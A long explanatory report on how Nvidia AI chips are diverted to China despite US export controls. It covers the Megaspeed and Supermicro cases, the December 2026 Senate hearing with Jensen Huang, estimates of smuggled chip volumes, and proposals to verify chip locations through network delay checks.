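Many of Nvidia's chips reach their users through other companies, and Nvidia knows less at each step. A typical route runs from TSMC and the firms that package and assemble the chip to a server maker, then perhaps to a distributor, and then to a neocloud (a company that rents out AI chips), whose customers use the chip over a network.

| Who has the chip | What Nvidia can normally see | What it can easily miss |
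|---|---|---|
| TSMC and assembly contractors | How many chips it ordered and received, and their serial numbers | Little that matters for diversion |
| Server maker | The direct customer and the quantity, and often the final buyer of a large order | The final buyer of a small order |
| Distributor or reseller | The buyer's name, if the distributor passes it on | Whether that buyer is genuine, and whether it resells |
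| Neocloud or other data-centre owner | The site, if the owner admits inspectors, and requests for support | Servers still in boxes, or moved after a visit |
| Customer renting the chip | Whatever the data-centre owner chooses to tell | Who the customer is and what it is running |

Nvidia's accounts distinguish between direct buyers and the companies that use the equipment. According to Libnanews' *Nvidia*, three direct buyers made up 14, 11 and 11 percent of revenue in the October 2026 quarter. A direct buyer may be a server builder or an integrator, so these may not be the three largest users. The location of a buyer's head office also doesn't show where the chips are.

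Jensen Huang gave senators much the same description on December 3, saying the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He added that data centres often leave servers in their boxes for weeks or months before installing them. An inspector who visits during that time can count the boxes but would have to open them to confirm what is inside.

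Nvidia has more to check when it sells to a wider range of buyers, some of them new companies with a short trading history. In the October quarter, it sold $60.1 billion of data-centre equipment to hyperscalers, the few very large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run their own data centres. It sold another $47.5 billion to a group of AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises. Sales to this second group grew by 195 percent in a year, compared with 71 percent for hyperscalers, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia doesn't say how much of that came from neoclouds.

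Nvidia can learn more about a large order than the table might suggest. For years buyers have wanted more of its best chips than it could supply, so Nvidia has had to decide who gets them, and customers who want chips early have reason to explain their plans. Nvidia can also refuse to deal with a company on suspicion alone, whereas BIS needs specific facts to put one on the Entity List. Nvidia doesn't have to publish its list of barred buyers or explain how it chose them.

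### What Nvidia has at stake in China

Nvidia does these checks and also profits from the sales. Customers headquartered in China brought it $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 26, 2026, about 8 percent of its revenue, according to the news site Observer, which cites the company's quarterly filing. The figure includes goods those customers received outside China and isn't limited to chips that need a licence. It leaves out any chips that intermediaries in Singapore or Malaysia bought and then smuggled into China.

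Eastland puts Nvidia's sales of less advanced chips to China at $2.4 billion for the following quarter, roughly 2 percent of revenue. This figure and the previous quarter's may not count the same things, so sales did not necessarily fall by two-thirds. By then Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s in China and was telling investors to expect no revenue from the country. The potential market is larger than current sales, and in 2025 Huang estimated it at about $50 billion a year.

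Tighter controls have cost the company money directly. When BIS required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter, for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use as planned. Some Chinese customers later obtained licences, but Nvidia's finance chief said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had shipped nothing under them as of August 27. By late October licensed sales had brought in only about $50 million, according to Game Industry Library (2025), a site that summarises company filings. Nvidia recovered part of the loss by selling about $650 million of H20s in sales that the restriction did not cover, which allowed it to release $180 million of its reserve (Nvidia, 2025).

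These sums explain why Nvidia wants looser rules, but they are weaker evidence of how carefully it screens buyers under the current ones. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can refuse a suspicious order for its best chips and sell them to someone else, so it loses little by being careful. The temptation to accept such orders is greater for chips like the H20, which Nvidia designed for China, and it would grow for every product if the shortage ended. Sales staff may also be more tempted than the company as a whole, since another customer's order doesn't necessarily replace the one they lose.

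The conflict is clearest in Nvidia's lobbying. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the Gain AI Act, which would have let American companies buy AI chips before sellers could send them to China. Nvidia argued publicly that it never turned away American customers to serve foreign ones, so the bill would restrict trade to solve a problem that didn't exist. With White House support, it successfully led the lobbying to remove the measure from the annual defence bill.

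At the December 2026 hearing, Huang told senators that the best chips should go to American companies. That sounded to Banks like the policy Nvidia had opposed, and he claimed that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. A year earlier, Huang had told reporters that the bill was "detrimental" to the United States. When Banks reminded him of this, Huang replied that he didn't recall the comment and didn't know the details of the bill, Eastland reports.

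Lobbying of this kind gives officials a reason to treat Nvidia's technical advice with care, though it is legal and doesn't show that Nvidia let restricted chips through. An industry group that included Nvidia had told Washington that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On November 30, 2026, with Congress about to act, Nvidia announced that some of its customers would have to use software that can track chips.

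### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia says it obeys the law but can't police the whole trade. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) described a global compliance team that evaluates sales, investigates buyers and looks for red flags. He listed new posts for a chief compliance officer and a vice-president of global intelligence. But he concluded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and asked for a partnership between industry and government. The testimony didn't give the size of the team, the number of orders it had refused or the number of buyers it had reported.

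The claim that Nvidia has a limited ability to see who ends up with its chips is largely fair. A company that sells to a server maker has no legal power over the server maker's customers, and a buyer who sets up a front company to deceive Nvidia may well deceive BIS too. But Nvidia sets many of its own terms of sale, so what it can see depends partly on how much information it has demanded. It could require server makers to name final buyers, or make inspection a condition of supply.

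Nvidia has changed its account of how much chip diversion takes place. In a 2025 interview with Bloomberg, Huang said that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. That year Nvidia also called data centres built from smuggled chips a losing proposition, because it services and supports only products sold through authorised channels. A lack of support would make a large smuggled cluster harder to run, but it does not show how many exist. In December 2026 Huang told the Senate that he believed servers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but he did not estimate how many.

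In his written denial, Huang said he believed Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them or would do so. This is narrower than the legal test, which also covers a seller who knew that diversion was highly probable or who avoided finding out. The statement could therefore be true without settling whether Nvidia had knowledge in the legal sense. At the hearing, Huang also made the broader claim that the company had complied with every export control law. No court or agency has publicly found otherwise.

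### The leadership crisis of November 2026

These questions became urgent because of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and is a former executive at Megaspeed. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, over possible smuggling. The New York Times reported on October 29, 2026 that American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing, which China's foreign ministry denies. Two weeks later, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion on whether she was a spy, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom*.

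Singapore's home affairs ministry said its authorities had not investigated her for espionage. They had looked into suspected offences involving inaccurate declarations and found insufficient evidence that she took part, IBTimes UK's *The Exact Tick-Tock* (2026) reports. Jensen Huang denies giving her confidential information and says he didn't believe she was a spy. He acknowledged that he had not told the board or the government about the relationship.

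On November 8 Nvidia's board opened an investigation, led by independent directors, into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. He resigned a few days later. On November 17 the board announced a committee on national security and export control (Betz 2026, *Nvidia adds board oversight of national security and export compliance*; Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia’s board sets up an export control committee after Huang’s exit*). The same day the board's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors that it did not intend to bring Huang back.

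Nvidia's board voted unanimously on November 22 to reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO. It cited "input from senior levels of the United States government" and said his return posed no national security risk, although its investigation was still under way. President Trump said he had pressed the directors to reinstate Huang and doubted they would have done so otherwise, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers criticise Nvidia decision to reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO*. Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked what the board had based its security judgement on.

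The new committee consists of independent directors and will hire lawyers with national security experience. The chief compliance officer will report to the board's governance committee, according to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*. This allows the officer to object to a lucrative sale even when the chief executive wants it, but the arrangement relies on directors who are willing to overrule him. The Korea Times' *Nvidia board's Huang reversal raises doubts about independence, critics say* (2026) reports that Mark Levine, who as New York City's comptroller helps manage pension funds that own Nvidia shares, said the reversal had proved that the board was not independent. Four of the ten directors joined in the 1990s, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026). Governance experts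 often treat long service as a warning sign, though it doesn't make a director biased.

### The hearing of December 3

Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened the hearing by asking whether companies could be "entrusted with America's most sensitive technology without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors about diversion. Huang answered that his statements had been truthful and that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

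Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had tried to inspect its chips at Megaspeed, and that after a while it got the impression "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". In June 2025, Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then put Megaspeed on a list of companies Nvidia would not sell to, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*.

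Nvidia can fairly call this a check that worked, since it cut off a large customer without waiting for the government. But Huang's "no diversion" interview came about five months after the ban. In October 2026, he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had counted every GPU deployed at Megaspeed. Even an accurate count of deployed chips could miss any that left the warehouse in boxes. Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. Because inspections were blocked, the lack of proof is weak evidence that no smuggling occurred.

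It is also unclear who was in charge of compliance. The Korea Times reports that, according to lawmakers, Huang had described Teter as responsible for it in a closed interview two days earlier, and Teter then told them he was not. Huang told senators that he had known of government investigations into Megaspeed since "sometime in 2024", but could not remember when he learned of Teter's ban. If that is right, Huang learned only afterwards that Nvidia's lawyers had stopped sales to a major customer for refusing inspections.

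The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission are investigating Nvidia over matters ranging from alleged smuggling to its accounting. California's justice department has asked whether advanced chips or confidential information may have gone to China. None of these inquiries has yet produced a public finding that Nvidia broke export control law.

The hearing also raised doubts about the government's side of the arrangement. Huang confirmed that he had given $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and attended a $1 million dinner at Trump's Florida estate. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, alleged that Huang's closeness to Trump had compromised national security. Nobody has shown that the gifts affected a licence or an investigation. But BIS answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president, and the president had just helped restore the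 head of the company that BIS regulates. Mollman and Feldman report that the committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

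## How do banned chips still reach China?

Smuggling usually starts with a sale that looks legal. A company in Malaysia or another third country buys servers, says it will use them there, and sends them on to China. Prosecutors have charged people with moving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of equipment this way, and suspect far more. Nobody knows the full amount, but recent estimates put it at a substantial share of China's computing power.

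### From a legal sale to a Chinese buyer

In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how it usually works. A shell company or distributor legally imports chips into a third country. Someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of chips or as many as 10,000.

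Smugglers have to deceive the seller about who owns the buyer and where the chips will end up. They use local owners and directors to make the buyer look independent, and a signed statement naming the buyer as the end user to hide the chips' real destination. They then have to get the chips past customs. Chinese dealers have told reporters about chips labelled as tea or toys, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security.

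Researchers at CNAS think two routes account for most of the trade. In one, shell companies buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud business that can order in bulk from server makers or chip companies, then send part of what it buys to China. A cloud business is harder to catch because it has a working data centre to show inspectors and a plausible reason to want thousands of chips.

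Once the chips are in China, dealers can sell them openly because Chinese law doesn't prohibit the trade. Resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). One distributor told the Financial Times that there was "no shortage" of chips.

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after BIS barred the H800 in October 2023. Gregory Allen told the House science committee in his *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of it before that month. By early 2024, industry sources were telling him about large H100 smuggling operations. That summer, reporters for The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which offered evidence that it had completed deals worth more than $100 million.

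### What prosecutors have charged

By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to a government statement quoted in Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. Three of the cases show how the methods vary with the size of the operation. The government didn't disclose in its announcements what first alerted investigators to any of them.

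In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allegedly used Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that had never handled a property deal, to buy the chips from an electronics dealer in Alabama. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two later shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 H200s. The group received more than $3.89 million from China.

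In a second investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s in about eight months, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, puts the number of chips believed to have reached China at 1,776. Agents seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. A court set Hsu's sentencing for February 18, 2026, with a maximum of ten years in prison.

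Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan in connection with Gatekeeper. They allege that buyers posed as American customers, or as customers in countries where no licence was necessary. A sale within the United States needs no export licence, so a smuggler who buys there avoids the checks that come with a foreign order. Gong's workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels at US warehouses with those of a made-up company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company, allegedly helped invent a story to get detained goods released.

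The largest case, from March 2026, concerns servers made by Supermicro. Prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a Southeast Asian firm, called Company-1 in the indictment, buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Many of these went from American factories to Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

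As Company-1's orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Liaw and the Taiwan manager worked to get the holds lifted, and that the manager arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space. The conspirators also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, surveillance cameras recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them to the dummies.

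Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*. The Taiwan manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro, which isn't a defendant, says the accused deceived it too.

Singapore and Taiwan have also brought cases. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its prosecutors need an offence under local law, such as lying to a supplier. In February 2025 its police arrested three men in a fraud case involving $390 million of servers. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that a case there against Aperia International and its associates now covers five people and six companies. Two of those companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions.

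In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over a scheme to smuggle servers to China, including a senior Nvidia manager whom they called the "central figure". The manager is the first Nvidia employee known to face charges over illegal exports. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), citing the Financial Times, says the scheme involved 130 servers containing B300 chips. The New York Times, which saw the indictment, reports that 74 servers worth nearly $40 million were smuggled to China.

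### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the company at the centre of Nvidia's crisis in November, rents out computing power, partly from data centres in Malaysia, and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It has not been charged with anything. It registered in Singapore in 2015 as 7Road International, a name it shared with a Shenzhen gaming company, and became Megaspeed in March 2023, according to International Business Times' *Megaspeed International*. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to business filings summarised in HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*.

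Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2023 to November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, which is about 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Most of the missing GPUs were probably Blackwells.

Those 50,000 chips may not all have gone to China, because some could have been in boxes, in transit, or delivered after Nvidia's count. Epoch AI therefore allows that anywhere from none to all of them were diverted. Nvidia's count of deployed GPUs, which Huang cited in October 2026, doesn't show how many were diverted. Reuters has since reported that Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, according to The Standard's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling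 probes* (2026). Contracts can include equipment the buyer never receives, so this figure doesn't enlarge the gap.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to the official timeline in Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, a month before Nvidia barred the company. In June American officials and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and questioned Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal side of the investigation and has since subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness.

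The sales ban apparently did not stop deliveries to Megaspeed. More than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips went to the company in the following eight months, according to shipping records cited in a New York Times investigation, republished by The Business Times as *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Server makers may have supplied some of it under earlier orders. Even so, deliveries on this scale make the ban weak evidence that Nvidia's checks work. An internal schedule also listed a meeting between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang in Beijing that July, though it isn't known whether they met.

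On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, but didn't say that diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed now needs a licence for anything covered by American export rules, and applications face a presumption of denial. This can cut off future supplies but doesn't recover chips that have already gone to China. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, asked why the listing had taken so long.

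Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his government was still investigating whether Megaspeed had broken local laws, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to re-export advanced American AI chips. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that Malaysia's trade ministry says it never gave one to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary there. Any Speedmatrix chips that left Malaysia since then would have left without permission, but Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, says there is no evidence that any did.

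Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. It also says Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs but hasn't said how many it owns. Some of the suspicion concerns Chinese companies using its chips remotely, which the rules largely allowed until recently, so evidence that Megaspeed had Chinese customers would not prove that it smuggled anything.

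### What a careful seller could have noticed

Megaspeed showed several warning signs before the investigation became public. It had shared a name with a Chinese gaming firm, and it was new to buying AI chips, a red flag on BIS's May 2025 list. Its assets had grown about ninetyfold in a year. Its parent company, Swiftdata, was formed in October 2023 and shared Megaspeed's office address and company secretary. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

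Megaspeed's ownership mattered because a company with a Chinese parent would have needed a licence for the same chips. A fast-growing data-centre business can have a short history and complicated ownership for innocent reasons, but a seller could have asked who owned and financed Megaspeed, and then compared each delivery with the number of servers running at its sites. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, asked in November whether Nvidia had known its client and made a robust effort to avoid selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies".

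Company-1 should have been easier to spot because, according to the indictment, it lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it was buying. A seller can check for this by comparing an order with the electricity and floor space at the buyer's data centre, and Supermicro's compliance team apparently came close to finding it out. But senior people there were allegedly able to work around the team. Better questionnaires wouldn't fix that, but unannounced inspections, or having an outside firm choose the auditor, might.

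Nvidia told Allen in spring 2025 that it checked whether customers had enough power to run their chips, where they were incorporated, who backed them and whether they had Chinese owners. But The New York Times found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance. Inspections can also fail when the buyer knows they are coming. In one reported deal, a broker arranged $120 million of servers for a Chinese appliance company, an order large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI nevertheless counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted.

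### How many chips?

Estimates of how many banned chips reach China cover different periods and use different units. Some are in chips, some in dollars, and some in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the chips' combined peak 8-bit speed.

| Source | Period | Finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | From 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median about 140,000 | Model extrapolating from reported cases |
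| Financial Times | April to July 2025 | More than $1 billion of chips | Contracts, company filings and interviews |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents; median 660,000 | Models of chips leaving legal channels and of sales inside China |
| C4ADS | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million | Trade records that name restricted chips |

The C4ADS total is small because it includes only shipments whose records mention a restricted chip, and smugglers have every reason to mislabel their shipments. The Financial Times figure, from *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, covers only the months when the US had blocked H20 sales to China and demand for smuggled chips was unusually high. Epoch AI converts it to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Neither C4ADS nor the Financial Times tried to estimate how much smuggling it had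 missed.

CNAS and Epoch AI have tried to estimate how many chips are smuggled into China. For 2024, CNAS ran a simulation thousands of times, using different plausible values each time for inputs such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It calls those data "patchy and likely unreliable", since dealers may advertise chips they don't have.

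Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. The first starts with public allegations of chips leaving legal channels, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for false claims and chips that never arrived, then scales it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its researchers think about a quarter of the smuggling is detected, but consider anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. They chose this range partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

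Estimates of the total depend heavily on a guess about how much of the trade has been detected. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. The total would be under 190,000 if investigators and reporters had detected 80 percent of the trade, but 1.5 million if they had detected 10 percent. Epoch AI's full calculation gives a similar range, 180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of about 530,000.

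The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters counted more than 70 distributors in one 2024 investigation and nearly 100 shops in another. Sales per dealer are much harder to establish, so Epoch AI uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adjusts for companies that smuggle chips for themselves, which gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

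The two methods give similar answers, which is mildly reassuring, but they aren't independent. Some of the same deals appear in both, and Epoch AI took several assumptions about dealers from CNAS. A ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 also builds on the CNAS figure for 2024, so all three estimates could easily share the same errors.

Epoch AI's total is higher partly because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were newer Blackwells, each counted as more than two H100s. For 2024 alone, its central estimate of 169,000 chips is not far above CNAS's.

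Researchers can also check for smuggling in customs data, without relying on dealers or indictments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, since exporters in Malaysia have a reason to mislabel the goods and importers in China don't. But countries' trade figures often differ anyway, because customs offices classify goods differently or record different countries of origin.

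No outsider can count the chips inside China. Researchers also can't tell how many smuggling operations have gone undetected, or whether a server that left a warehouse in Malaysia ended up in a Chinese data centre. Chips that could transmit their location might remove these uncertainties, but better modelling won't.

### Is diversion trivial?

In 2025 Huang dismissed large-scale smuggling as implausible. He told reporters in Taipei that a Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes, "so you're not going to be putting that into your pocket or ..."

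The weight of the hardware does little to stop smugglers who can hire a freight company. In the Taiwanese case, one defendant texted to ask that the driver "prepare a forklift, electric preferred". Smugglers can also avoid the heaviest systems, because Nvidia's chips come in much smaller servers as well as full racks. Losing Nvidia's support is a real drawback, but buyers who pay well above the list price evidently accept it.

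Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provide about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, so even a large smuggling trade would be small compared with Nvidia's total sales. But those chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power and have three times the capacity of the H20s it imported legally before the April 2025 restriction. At the low end of Epoch AI's range, they would make up about a fifth of China's total. CNAS's median estimate is lower, at 10 percent of the AI training capacity China added in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

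Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's starting total, and no court has ruled on the allegations against either. If both sets of allegations were entirely wrong, the rest would total about 30,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 to 3 percent of China's compute. Diversion might then look close to trivial, unless much more had gone undetected. But the Supermicro indictment includes camera footage and specific shipments, so those allegations are unlikely to be entirely wrong. On present evidence, diversion is probably more than trivial for China, though its exact share of the country's compute remains very uncertain.

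### Penalties and rewards

The defendants in these cases face up to 20 years in prison for each export violation, and those in the Florida case face up to ten more for each smuggling count. A convicted company such as Hao Global can be fined twice what it gained. But these penalties deter only people who expect to be caught, and many of those who profit are in China, where the trade is legal. CNAS estimated that three smuggling deals reported in the press probably earned $140 million in profit, compared with the $55 million a year that BIS had for enforcement.

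EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has also said shipments of advanced chips to five more countries will need licences, with an exception for American-headquartered firms. Licensing would let officials see orders before they ship, although a convincing front company could still fool them.

Congress has considered paying insiders to report smuggling. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected because of their tips. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for tips and 60 days to open an investigation after receiving a credible one. The bill would forbid employers to punish staff for lawful reports, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The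 Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House.

CNAS, which recommended a whistleblower reward programme, calculates that several of the 2024 cases could each have led to fines of more than $200 million, enough for a reward of $20 million to $60 million. That might persuade an employee to report a superior who overrode a compliance hold. It would do less to expose a shell company in Malaysia, because BIS pays rewards out of fines it has collected, and a company that has dissolved and sent its money abroad is unlikely to pay a fine.

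## Can chips be made to report their location?

Once a server has been delivered, an official who wants to know where it is must usually trust the buyer or send someone to look. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that US authorities arrested a man on October 1, 2026, accusing him of shipping more than $300 million of GPU servers to China with papers that named Malaysia and Singapore. A check over the internet could test the locations given in such papers. Nvidia's recent chips already contain most of what the check needs, and Congress is close to requiring exporters to use it or another way of tracking their chips.

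### How the check works

The method relies on "landmark" servers at known sites around the world. Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Malaysia.

1. A landmark in Singapore sends the chip a new random number, signed so that the chip can tell who is asking, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and returns the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. Only the holder of that key could have produced it, and only after the number arrived.
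4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches the landmark 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent its request, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A circle of that radius around Singapore includes all of peninsular Malaysia and no part of mainland China. A round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious checker would use a radius of 1,500 kilometres, which still leaves Shenzhen well outside the circle.

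A smuggler can delay a chip's answer but can't make it arrive sooner. Putting an ordinary computer in Malaysia to receive the question doesn't help, because it would have to forward the number to the chip in China and wait for the signature. Satellite positioning would be more precise, but it is easier to fake and its signals often can't get through data centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

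### What an answer proves

A fast answer proves that the chip is somewhere inside the circle, but not exactly where. With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where their circles overlap, which is still likely to be the size of a region.

A slow answer proves much less than a fast one. The chip might be in China, or it might be in Malaysia behind a congested network. *AI compute governance*, a forum post, discusses this source of false alarms. Repeating the check and keeping the fastest result removes some of the noise. But a smuggler can always slow the answers down, so a landmark near China may never get the fast reply that would expose a diverted chip. It makes more sense to require the owner to show that the chip is where it should be. CNAS recommended this in 2025, urging chip designers to give owners a way to prove that their chips weren't in China.

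Proving that a chip is outside China is harder near the border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so even a landmark server in the same building as the chip would need a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip isn't across the border. That limit includes the time the chip takes to sign the number the server sends.

A chip kept offline cannot respond to a location check. A missing response is informative only if the checker has a list of the chips that should respond and a rule for how often. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore suggests combining the checks with a central register of chips. Even then, many chips will fail to respond for innocent reasons, such as being under repair or in a server that is still in its box. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that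 the checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers tend to move them. The checks can alert the seller before the next order, but the first shipment may already be in China.

That would still have been useful in the cases prosecutors have described. A dummy server with a genuine serial-number sticker has no key, so it can't sign anything. At Megaspeed, regular checks could have given Nvidia a list of the chips that had never responded, months or years before anyone compared import records with a count of the chips.

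### Checks, visits and promises

In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared methods of locating chips. According to the summary on CSET's *Export controls* page, the two best methods are delay-based checks and physical inspections, and delay-based checks are the more cost-effective of the two. CSET recommends using delay-based checks, backed up by a small number of inspections.

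| Method | Cost | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based check | Low once landmarks are in place | Can cover every connected chip, often | Can't see chips that are offline |
| Physical inspection | High, since someone must travel to each site | Can find boxed and offline chips | Rare, and a warned owner can prepare |
| Video inspection | Moderate | Needs no travel | An owner can stage or fake the footage |
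| Sworn statement | Very low | Creates legal liability for a lie | Only as honest as the person signing |
| Inventory software | Low | Shows which chips are running | The owner controls the servers it runs on |

The argument for combining automatic checks with inspections is that BIS has too few inspectors. The checks could identify the few sites where many chips have stopped responding, and inspectors could visit those first.

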